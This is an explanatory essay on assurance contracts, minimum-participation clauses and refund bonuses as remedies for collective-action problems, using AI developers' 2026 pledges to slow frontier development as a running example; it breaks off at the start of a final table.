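# Conditional restraint: assurance contracts, minimum-participation clauses and pledges to hold back if others do

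## Why restraint becomes harder as the number of actors grows

Restraint means holding back from something privately profitable, such as emitting a gas, testing a weapon or training a stronger AI model, because it endangers others. When enough actors hold back, everyone benefits, including those who carried on as before. If restraint is unconditional, each actor therefore has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without holding back itself. This problem often grows with the number of actors. Promises of conditional restraint, in which an actor holds back on condition that others do too, are one family of remedies.

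AI companies gave an unusually open example in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. But Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He left limits on the pace of progress to a later step that requires coordination across the industry, and he placed agreement with authoritarian governments after that. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promptly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

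The companies could in theory slow down at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but competition and the prospect of record stock offerings discourage them from doing so. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks each company is unwilling to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. Two months earlier, 1,386 staff of frontier developers (those building models at or near the most capable level) had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow unilaterally. By November, Amodei had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work, and had proposed legislation to set speed limits for the whole industry.

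### Chicken with many players

A simple model captures much of this. There are *n* actors, and each either restrains or does not. If at least *k* of them restrain, every actor receives a benefit *b*. Each actor who restrains pays a cost *c*, whether or not the others follow, and *b* is greater than *c*. What a single actor gets then depends on how many of the others restrain:

| Others who restrain | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from carrying on |
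|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* |

This is a form of n-person chicken, a game in which enough players must yield to avoid disaster and each prefers that others yield. The name comes from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods*, a 1982 paper by Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward, argued that many problems of collective provision have this structure, although theorists had usually treated them as prisoner's dilemmas.

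Martin calls the AI companies' position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do. In chicken, restraint is the better choice only in the middle row of the table, where exactly one more restrainer would avert the disaster. Which game fits a given developer depends largely on what it believes about its rivals. A company that thinks its own slowdown could avert the disaster is playing chicken. A company convinced that some competitor will build the dangerous system without slowing down expects to be in the top row, where restraint looks like pure loss. Amodei expresses a version of this worry about Chinese projects, which he expects to pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their current lead.

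In Chicken, an actor also gains by committing itself early and visibly to carrying on, which makes it harder to negotiate a slowdown. If the actors choose in turn and each can see the earlier choices, the first *n* − *k* refuse to hold back because they know that the last *k* will have nobody left to rely on and will restrain themselves.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The best-studied case is *k* = 1, in which a single restrainer is enough. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced it as the *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). *Let Me, or Let George* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives an everyday example. Many commuters drive past debris on a busy road. One telephone call would get it cleared, but each driver can suppose that another has already called.

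The game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one actor volunteers, and any of them would be fine for the group. But nothing in the game determines who volunteers, and actors in identical positions who cannot assign the role must each decide in the same way. Theorists therefore look at the symmetric equilibrium, in which every actor abstains with the same probability, *q*.

The derivation is short, and Kopányi-Peuker (2018) sets it out in *Yes, I'll do it*. An actor will randomise only if both choices pay equally well. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining yields *b* unless all *n* − 1 others abstain as well, so its expected value is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). Setting the two equal gives

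*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

Nobody volunteers when all *n* actors abstain, which happens with probability *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If volunteering costs half of what it brings each actor (*c*/*b* = 0.5), the figures are these:

| Actors (*n*) | Chance that a given actor volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
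| 20 | 4% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

Each actor volunteers less often in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the group as a whole fails more often, even though it has more potential volunteers. The equation for *q* explains why. For an actor to be indifferent between volunteering and abstaining, the chance that all the *others* abstain must equal *c*/*b*, whatever the group's size. The actor would abstain if that chance were lower and volunteer if it were higher. The others are therefore exactly as reliable in a group of twenty as in a pair, but the actor is less likely to volunteer if they all abstain. If *c*/*b* is 0.5, each member of a pair abstains half the time, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen still all abstain half the time, but the remaining actor almost never volunteers, so the chance of disaster is close to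 50%.

The chance that enough actors restrain themselves falls as their number rises, which is called the group-size effect. In the volunteer's dilemma, the risk of failure approaches but never exceeds *c*/*b*, and most of the increase occurs by the time the group has five members. Even so, Diekmann pointed out that an actor's expected payoff in equilibrium is no better than it could secure by volunteering outright. The group therefore loses all the savings it could have made by having one member act for everyone.

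### When one restrainer is not enough

One company's slowdown would hardly settle the AI problem, and one country's emission cuts do not settle the climate. For thresholds above one, the standard analysis is Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. An actor's restraint now makes a difference only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others restrain. In that position the actor is pivotal: its joining decides whether the group meets the threshold. If each actor restrains with probability *p*, the chance of being pivotal is

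C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) · *p*^(*k*−1) · (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) counts the ways of choosing *k* − 1 restrainers from the *n* − 1 others. Actors are willing to restrain with that probability only if this chance equals *c*/*b*.

When success requires at least two actors to hold back, universal refusal is always an equilibrium, because a lone restrainer achieves nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, somebody would always want to step in if everyone else refused. Nöldeke and Peña prove that even in the best symmetric equilibrium, both the chance of success and each actor's expected payoff fall as the group grows. If two restrainers are needed (*k* = 2) and the cost-to-benefit ratio *c*/*b* is 0.2, their condition gives a 96% chance of success for three actors, 91% for four and 76% for twenty. If *c*/*b* is 0.4, a group of up to seven has some chance of success, but a group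 of eight has none. With eight actors, no probability of restraint *p* makes an actor pivotal often enough to justify the cost, so universal refusal is the only symmetric equilibrium.

They read the result as support for the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." Their proof holds the threshold fixed while the group grows. If the threshold rises in proportion to the group, as it would if a set share of all emitters had to cut back, total collapse occurs at some finite group size, however small the cost.

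### What experimenters have found

Laboratory groups do better than the theory predicts, at least when one volunteer is enough. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of two to twelve and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that outcomes with no volunteer became rarer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that, across the wider literature, experimenters also tend to confirm the drop in individual willingness but typically fail to find the predicted drop in collective success.

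Kopányi-Peuker ran the test with much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decide once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. For groups of 15, the equilibrium formula predicts about a 52% chance of at least one volunteer with the low cost and 21% with the high one. The share of people who volunteered did not fall steadily as groups grew. With the low cost, it was 31% in groups of 3, 20% in groups of 15, 23% in groups of 39 and 21% in groups of about 100.

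There are two main explanations. One is that people sometimes pick the less profitable option, by mistake or on a whim, so a large group will nearly always contain somebody who volunteers. Goeree and colleagues could account for their results by adding a single parameter for this noise. The other is that some people like to be the one who helps. In an experiment where a volunteer gave up a dollar or more to compensate an unlucky group member, Bergstrom and colleagues classed between 15% and 36% of subjects as "let-me-do-it" types, who stepped forward as soon as they could. "Last-resort" types would act if nobody else did but preferred somebody else to do it, which is roughly how the AI companies describe their own position.

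This reassurance probably doesn't extend very far to restraint among companies or states, both because it rests on a single laboratory result and because there are specific reasons to doubt that the result applies to them.

Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier of AI, and in Kopányi-Peuker's low-cost groups of three, 67% had a volunteer, close to the 65% that theory predicts. More importantly, a single enthusiast is enough only when the group needs just one volunteer (*k* = 1). Bergstrom and colleagues likewise write that such types overcome free riding "unless widespread participation is needed." Evidence on group size with higher thresholds is scarce, so the group-size effect rests mainly on theory in the cases that matter most here.

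### Fear and free riding

The payoff table shows two separate reasons for not restraining. The first is fear of restraining alone. In the top row, too few others restrain, so an actor who does loses *c* and gains nothing. The second is the wish to free ride. In the bottom row, enough others already restrain, so an actor who joins them loses *c* for a benefit it would have had anyway.

An actor may refuse to hold back because it fears that too few others will, or because it hopes to free ride on those who do. Which motive matters depends on the threshold *k*, the number of the *n* actors who must hold back to secure the benefit. When *k* = 1, free riding is the only problem, because a lone volunteer always secures the benefit. When *k* = *n*, a single refusal ruins the effort, so nobody can free ride and only fear remains. At thresholds in between, an actor may have both motives, and an observer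 can find it hard to tell them apart. A company that says it won't slow down because its rivals might not follow may be sincere, or it may be hoping that they slow down without it.

A conditional promise protects an actor from restraining alone, provided the others keep their word, because it owes nothing until enough of them have joined. The promise does not by itself prevent free riding. An actor that expects *k* others to join still does better by staying out, and the promise changes that actor's decision only if it makes the actor pivotal.

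Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested fear and free riding separately. Some groups had a money-back guarantee, which removed the fear of losing a contribution if the effort failed. Others had an enforced "fair share" rule, which prevented free riding by making everyone pay if the effort succeeded. Across three replications, contributions were no higher with the guarantee than in an ordinary dilemma without one, but they were significantly higher with the fair-share rule. The researchers had expected the guarantee to fail, because people who think it will persuade others to contribute may conclude that the effort will succeed without them. Subjects' expectations partly supported this explanation, though the researchers thought other motives also played a part.

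### Three remedies and their parts

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds its signers only if enough others sign. Conditional money-back guarantees, which Lee (2012) discusses in *Gaining Assurances*, are similar commercial arrangements and include the offers of daily-deal websites such as Groupon. A company that holds back cannot recover the lost months the way a buyer can recover money, so a contract for restraint has to keep the duty from starting until enough signers have joined.

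A minimum-participation clause serves a similar purpose in a treaty by delaying entry into force until a set number or share of states has ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both have such clauses. A conditional pledge is a public promise to hold back if others do, made without a binding contract. Most offers by AI developers to slow down together are conditional pledges.

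Each remedy needs four parts. The threshold is the number or share of actors who must join before the promise binds anyone. The trigger is the event or finding that turns the promise into a duty to act. It may be the last required signature or something outside the agreement, such as a test result showing that a model has become dangerous. The parties also need a way to check whether the others are holding back, which is the purpose Amodei gives for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Finally, a breach must have a consequence, or a party could join, wait for the others to stop, and carry on. That consequence may be a penalty, a loss of reputation or the release of the other parties from their promises.

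## How an assurance contract changes each actor's choice

An assurance contract changes one row of the payoff table. If too few others sign, an actor who has signed owes nothing and gets 0 instead of −*c*. The other two rows stay the same, so an actor can still do better by free riding. The effect of this change depends heavily on the threshold.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save, distinguished two games with many players. Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) defines the first, the isolation paradox, as a prisoner's dilemma in which all players defect although they would all prefer universal cooperation. In the second, the assurance problem (*k* = *n* in the notation used here), a player does best to cooperate if everybody else cooperates and to defect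 otherwise. The only obstacle to cooperation in this game is the players' lack of confidence in one another, which is enough to leave them all defecting.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), begins with ice hockey. After a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green, a Boston player, *Newsweek* quoted a player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one because the others didn't. If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Schelling generalised from such cases to any either-or choice that affects other people. He defined *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. If *k* equals *n*, the total number of people, the only contract worth signing is one that everybody signs. If *k* is smaller,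 a coalition of *k* can still gain, though the free riders outside it gain more. Schelling's solutions included coercion, enforceable contracts, central decisions and "some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's." An assurance contract is an enforceable contract that includes such a condition.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, shows what the condition does and does not fix. A town faces a flood, and only a dike six feet high will stop the river. The mayor can leave people to turn up as they please, announce that work will start only if enough of them volunteer, or announce that it will start only if everyone does. One resident's payoffs are then as follows:

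| Resident's choice | No condition | Only if enough volunteer | Only if everyone volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, others do not | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays home, others do not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps, others do too | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Stays home, others help | 950 | 950 | 0 |

The first announcement removes the loss of 100 but leaves the free rider's extra 50, while the second removes both. Tabarrok credits Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz, who wrote in 1991, with recognising that lack of assurance and free riding are separate obstacles. His example is a town whose residents would never knowingly free ride but do not know this about one another. Each would help if the others did, but may stay home to avoid wasting effort on half a dike. The mayor's first announcement would be enough for that town, but might not be for one with ordinary self-interested residents.

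### The decision rule

The dike example treats "the others" as a block. To see what happens when some sign and some do not, let *X* be the number of other actors who sign. With an assurance contract, the payoffs are:

| Others who sign (*X*) | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* |

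An actor who signs gets *b* − *c* whenever at least *k* − 1 others sign, because its own signature makes up the number. An actor who stays out gets *b* whenever at least *k* others sign. It is indifferent between the two when

(*b* − *c*) · P(*X* ≥ *k* − 1) = *b* · P(*X* ≥ *k*).

The event *X* ≥ *k* − 1 covers two cases, *X* = *k* − 1 and *X* ≥ *k*. Subtracting *b* · P(*X* ≥ *k*) from both sides therefore leaves

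*b* · P(*X* = *k* − 1) = *c* · P(*X* ≥ *k* − 1),

and dividing gives the decision rule:

P(*X* = *k* − 1) / P(*X* ≥ *k* − 1) = *c*/*b*.

The left side is the chance that an actor's signature was needed, given that the actor signed and the contract took effect. The actor should sign if this chance is above *c*/*b* and stay out if it is below.

Without a contract, the condition is *b* · P(*X* = *k* − 1) = *c*. Economists call this the case without a refund, since they usually study contributions of money. For restraint, it means holding back before knowing whether enough others will. The actor loses *c* whether or not they do, so it weighs *c* against *b* times the unconditional probability of being pivotal. Under the contract, the actor loses *c* only if the threshold is met, so it can ignore every case in which the effort fails.

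This makes complete collapse less likely. Suppose each of the others signs with probability *p*. Without a contract, there may be no value of *p* at which an actor is pivotal often enough for restraint to be worthwhile. With a contract, the ratio in the decision rule starts close to 1 when the others rarely sign, because if they reach the threshold at all, they have probably only just reached it. For any *k* below *n*, the ratio then falls steadily to zero as *p* rises to 1. It therefore equals *c*/*b* exactly once, so there is always one symmetric equilibrium in which the contract has some chance of success.

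Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed the game with and without refunds. They found that for every equilibrium without refunds in which actors randomise, there is a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

The contract helps some groups much more than others. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.4, the group of eight that needs two restrainers has no chance of success without a contract and a 58% chance with one. In a group of twenty with the same threshold and a ratio of 0.2, the contract raises the chance only from 75.6% to 77.5%. Actors in the second group have little fear of restraining alone even without a contract, because the chance of that happening is only 7%.

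### When one signature is enough, and when every signature is needed

If *k* = 1, the contract takes effect as soon as anyone signs. P(*X* ≥ 0) is 1, so the decision rule shrinks to P(*X* = 0) = *c*/*b*, or

(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

This is the equation for the volunteer's dilemma. A lone signer is bound by its own signature, so signing is the same as volunteering. The contract therefore changes nothing, and the group-size effect remains.

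At the other end, *k* = *n* and the contract takes effect only if everybody signs. There are only *n* − 1 others, so *X* can never reach *k*, and every signer is pivotal whenever the contract takes effect. The ratio in the decision rule is therefore 1, which is always greater than *c*/*b*. An actor that refuses always gets 0, while one that signs gets *b* − *c* if all the others sign and 0 otherwise. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better.

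With a contract, an actor no longer has to guess what the others will do, which is what made restraint so difficult in large groups. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5, everyone's restraint is needed, and each actor thinks each of the others has a 95% chance of restraining. Without a contract, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that *all* the others restrain exceeds 50%. In a group of five, that chance is 81%, so an actor would restrain. In a group of twenty, it is 38%, so the actor would not, even though it trusts each of the others just as much. With a contract, it should sign in both cases. If all actors choose this weakly dominant option, the contract is certain to succeed in the model, whatever the size of the group.

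### A threshold of four fifths

Between these two extremes, the contract helps, but the group-size effect returns. Suppose 80% of the actors must sign and *c*/*b* is 0.5.

With five actors, the threshold is four. An actor's signature matters if exactly three of the other four sign, which happens with probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*). All four sign with probability *p*⁴. The decision rule is therefore

4*p*³(1 − *p*) / [4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴] = 0.5.

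The two terms in the denominator must be equal, so 4(1 − *p*) = *p* and *p* = 0.8. At that probability, each actor faces these prospects:

| Others who sign | Probability | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.5*b* | 0 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.5*b* | *b* |

Signing and not signing both have an expected value of about 0.41*b*, so the actor is willing to randomise. The contract succeeds if four or five actors sign. Exactly four sign with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%, and all five sign with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the contract succeeds with probability 74%. Without a contract, an actor's chance of being pivotal peaks at 42%, when *p* is 0.75. Nobody restrains, because that chance is too low to justify a cost of half the benefit.

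The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Actors (*n*) | Signatures needed (*k*) | Chance that a given actor signs | Chance that the contract succeeds | Chance of success without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 74% | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 75% | 53% | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 72% | 29% | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 68% | 0.5% | 0 |

The contract clearly helps a group of five actors but does almost nothing for a group of a hundred. With five actors, the total can exceed the threshold by at most one signature. With twenty, it can exceed the threshold by up to four, so the contract is more likely to take effect even without a given signer. Actors will keep signing only if their signatures are needed in half of the cases where the contract takes effect. In a larger group, that requires each actor to be less willing to sign, so the group misses the threshold more often.

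As the group grows, the chance of success falls towards zero. Near an 80% threshold in a very large group, each possible total of signatures is about *p*/[4(1 − *p*)] times as likely as the total one below it. Reaching the threshold exactly accounts for half of all successes only if this factor is one half, which makes *p* equal to two thirds. A very large group whose members each sign with probability two thirds will almost never reach 80%. The same reasoning applies to any required share below 100%, because the proportion that signs settles below the proportion needed.

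Adding actors reduces the chance of success less when the threshold stays fixed. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the chance still falls with group size when contributors get refunds, provided the cost is below a cutoff that depends on *k*. They leave the question open for higher costs. But the fall can be modest. With two signatures needed and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, the decision rule gives a 97% chance of success for three actors and 77.5% for twenty, and the chance levels off at about 74% as the group grows further.

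Which of these cases applies depends on whether outsiders can undo the benefit. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a crowded harbour. Once enough shipowners join to pay for a lighthouse, it does not matter how many others use its light. But if a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it, the number of owners who must join depends on how many there are in total. With 100 owners, it is enough if 90 operate a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour alongside the other ten. With 120 owners, all of them must join. Restraint is usually more like the harbour, because those who carry on add to the danger, so it is often too optimistic to assume a fixed threshold.

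### Exactly enough signatures, or none

These percentages assume that identical actors all sign with the same probability. The contract also has equilibria in which some actors definitely sign and others definitely do not.

In one type of equilibrium, exactly *k* actors sign. Each signer is pivotal and would lose *b* − *c* by leaving, while an outsider would only take on a cost by joining. The contract is certain to succeed, and Palfrey and Rosenthal found that this equilibrium exists with or without refunds. But outsiders get *b* and signers only *b* − *c*, so everybody would prefer to be an outsider. There are 5 ways to choose the signers in the group of five, 45 in the group of ten and 4,845 in the group of twenty. An assurance contract does not determine who signs, so somebody has to settle that, perhaps through negotiation or a fixed order of signing. The percentages in the table show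 what happens if nobody does.

In the other type of equilibrium, the contract fails. If *k* is at least two, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, as does any other outcome with up to *k* − 2 signatures, because one more signature would not bring the contract into force. Refunds add equilibria of this kind because an actor that has signed a failed contract loses nothing and has no reason to withdraw, whereas without refunds it would gain by abandoning its restraint.

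Universal refusal looks fragile when signing takes no effort. An actor who sees even a tiny chance that others will sign by mistake should sign too, because a threshold reached by accident will most likely be reached exactly, which would make that actor's signature decisive. But Tabarrok points out that even a small effort, such as walking to the town hall to sign, is enough to make refusal stable. Anyone who expects the others to stay home should then stay home as well, so the expectation fulfils itself. This applies even when the contract requires everyone to sign, because signers will have wasted their effort if it fails. Ratifying a treaty or negotiating a pledge with competitors takes much more effort than walking to the town hall.

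In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) reached a more hopeful result by letting people choose how much to contribute. In their streetlight example, residents offer any sums they like, and a collector builds the light if the total covers its cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the full cost alone. This equilibrium can survive even if the neighbours occasionally make mistakes, provided each thinks the other's most likely mistake is to pay for the whole light.

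But nobody has a good reason to offer 1 for something worth 0.6. Once each neighbour rules out such offers by the other, any offer below 0.4 is pointless because it can't complete the total. Both therefore offer more than 0.4, and the equilibrium with no light disappears. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that, for any number of people, in every equilibrium that survives this kind of elimination, people build the light if it is worth more to them in total than it costs, and nobody pays more than it is worth to them.

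Free riding disappears because the offers add up to exactly the cost, which makes every contributor pivotal. Under the 80% contract, each actor offers all or nothing, and the total can overshoot. To get the same effect with restraint, actors would need to offer it in finely adjustable amounts and agree on those amounts. For the light, one neighbour could pay 0.45 and the other 0.55, or the reverse, but if both offer 0.45 there is no light. The theorem shows that each surviving equilibrium is efficient, but not how people arrive at the same one. It also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else.

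Experiments with money offer mixed evidence that refunds help. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, varied the appeals that a university sent to 3,000 households. Promising a refund if the campaign missed its goal increased contributions, as Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts. In the laboratory, *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Almost all groups reached the threshold anyway, and contributions brought some return even below it, so contributing without a refund carried less risk. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, report that coordination often failed in their one-shot experiment, across a range of thresholds and refund rates.

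*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that people get stuck in the bad equilibria. Groups of ten had two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 experimental dollars and were worth at least 469 to the group. Subjects could watch the total rise and add to their pledges at any time. With ordinary refunds, campaigns that started slowly failed, typically by a large margin. Hardly anyone pledged more near the end to save them, although the money would have been refunded if the campaign still failed. As a remedy, Tabarrok proposes a refund bonus, which is paid to people who signed a contract if it fails.

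### What the model takes for granted

The decision rule relies on four assumptions. One is that the actors are equal, so the same value of *c*/*b* applies to all of them and it makes no difference which *k* sign. Among real companies or countries, a contract could gather enough signatures and still lack the party whose restraint matters most. Another is that the actors know one another's payoffs. If they do not, an actor cannot tell how likely the others are to sign, and a contract that requires everyone to sign can fail because one party is unwilling and nobody else knew.

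The third assumption is that the contract is enforceable, so every actor that signs also restrains. In practice, an actor might sign and secretly carry on. If exactly *k* actors sign and one of them cheats, the contract takes effect with only *k* − 1 actors restraining, and each of those loses *c* for nothing. This is the loss the contract was meant to prevent, so actors who suspect such cheating have as much reason to be afraid as they had before.

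Finally, the benefit arrives all at once when the threshold is met, and further restraint adds nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman show why this matters by adding a second streetlight. Each of two neighbours values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so both are worth building. But if the neighbours raise 2.3, at least one is paying 1 or more. That neighbour can offer 1 less and lose only the second light, worth 0.7. Building both lights, the efficient outcome, is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the collector refunds offers that fall short.

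Many dangers are probably more like the row of streetlights than the dike, because each additional actor that holds back makes everyone slightly safer. An actor that stays out then loses only a small part of the benefit and avoids the whole sacrifice. Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising money for one light at a time and stopping at the first round that falls short. This turns a gradual benefit into a series of steps, although they need stricter assumptions about how people reason to guarantee an efficient result. A restraint agreement could similarly start with a modest limit and set a separate threshold for each tighter one.

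## Refund bonuses and what experiments with them found

A refund bonus is paid to the signers of a contract if it fails. It is meant to keep people from refusing to sign because they expect failure, since their refusal can cause the contract to fail. Tabarrok proposed the bonus in 1998. In his version, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, a sponsor promises to pay it.

### How the bonus changes the choice

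Let *r* be the bonus. It changes only the top row of the payoff table:

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | *r* | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* |

Suppose a contract needs at least two signatures and nobody intends to sign. Any actor can now gain by signing and collecting *r* when the contract fails, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium. The same incentive exists whenever fewer than *k* − 1 actors intend to sign. If exactly *k* − 1 intend to sign, one more signer brings the contract into force and gains *b* − *c*. So whenever the contract would otherwise fail, someone who doesn't intend to sign would do better by signing.

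Tabarrok's essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives a small example. Ten people each value a project at $100, and it costs $800. The contract asks each of them for $80, takes effect only if all ten sign, and pays each signer $5 if it fails. A person who signs gains $5 if anyone else refuses and $20 if the other nine sign, while a person who stays out gains nothing either way. Signing is therefore strictly better whatever the others do, whereas without the bonus it would be no better than staying out if anyone else refused.

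The bonus in such a case can be tiny, as long as it outweighs the trouble of signing. If everyone sees the logic and signs, the sponsor never pays it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising a payment that then isn't needed.

But the example requires all ten signatures. A reader of *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if *k* is smaller than *n*, a free rider still has no reason to sign a contract that will reach its threshold anyway. In the Foresight Institute's seminar summary *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok replied to a similar question that everyone signs for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold, so in theory the contract succeeds in every equilibrium.

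That reply addresses the risk of failure but not who bears the burden. In the equilibria Tabarrok has in mind, exactly *k* actors sign, and the bonus does not determine which ones. In the volunteer's dilemma (*k* = 1), the bonus has no effect, because a contract that needs only one signature cannot fail once someone has signed it.

### Bonuses in the crowdfunding laboratory

The crowdfunding experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which slow campaigns collapsed under ordinary refunds, also tested two refund bonuses. If a campaign failed, one bonus paid contributors 20% of their pledges, and the other paid 20% only on pledges made in the first of the two minutes.

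| Bonus | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns (target 300) | Average bonus bill per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% on early pledges only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

The early bonus raised the success rate by 23.5 percentage points, or 54%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that bonuses can raise it by 50% or more. The bonus on all pledges raised it by 39%, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Less generous designs had smaller effects, with an early bonus of 10% producing a success rate of 49% and four fixed-sum bonuses producing rates between 48% and 63%. The Foresight Institute's summary therefore overstates the results by crediting every kind of bonus with about 20 extra percentage points.

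The bonus on all pledges also gave people a reason to wait. With it, 94% of campaigns reached the point where a single contributor would profit by paying the rest, compared with 65% without a bonus. But the typical campaign got there only ten seconds before the deadline, which left little time for anyone to act. When only early pledges earned the bonus, the typical campaign reached that point just before the halfway mark. Success rates still fell over successive rounds in all three treatments, as subjects increasingly waited for one another.

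Sponsors had to pay the early bonus in a third of the campaigns that offered it, although in theory they should never have to. Cason and colleagues calculate that this bonus could still pay for itself. If a sponsor raised 300 for a project that cost it 273, it would earn an average of 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus, 15.4 with no bonus, and only 3.1 with the bonus on all pledges.

Tabarrok helped run this test of his own invention, so results from other teams matter. In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) tested a much larger payment with groups of five to seven. The payment equalled 100% of the minimum pledge that qualified for it, and it significantly increased the chance that groups funded the project.

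Tabarrok cites the first refund-bonus experiment, Cason and Zubrickas's *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), as evidence that bonuses increase provision. Liu and colleagues read it as showing that bonuses generally brought no significant improvement over ordinary refunds, except in some environments and periods.

### The holdout experiment

In crowdfunding, people can pledge any sum, and one person can cover what another doesn't give. But a company or state deciding whether to join an agreement often faces a yes-or-no choice. An experiment on land sales, which Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2026, comes closer to that situation. Tabarrok describes it in *Breaking Ground*, a post on Marginal Revolution.

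They studied the holdout problem, which arises when a buyer wants to combine separately owned assets, such as neighbouring plots, that are worth more together than apart. In each round, every owner chose whether to accept an offer. The sale went through only if enough owners accepted, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. The authors describe these incentives as a volunteer's dilemma, although the sale needed more than one volunteer. With the bonus, owners who had accepted received a payment if the sale fell through.

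By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher with the bonus than without it, groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often, and efficiency had also risen. The timing is encouraging because it means the gain was more than a first reaction to an unfamiliar offer.

The paper's theory explains how a moderate change in individual behaviour can have such a large effect on the group. Besides eliminating the equilibria in which the sale fails for certain, the bonus improves the symmetric equilibrium, in which all owners accept with the same probability. Adding the bonus to the decision rule for an assurance contract gives

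*b* · P(*X* = *k* − 1) + *r* · P(*X* < *k* − 1) = *c* · P(*X* ≥ *k* − 1),

where *X* is again the number of others who sign. The left side is what an actor can gain by signing, either by completing the threshold or by collecting the bonus. The right side is the cost it expects to bear if the contract takes effect.

Take the earlier contract with an 80% threshold and a cost of half the benefit, and add a bonus of one fifth of the cost. The rule then gives:

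| Actors (*n*) | Signatures needed (*k*) | Chance that a given actor signs, with bonus | Chance of success without bonus | Chance of success with bonus |
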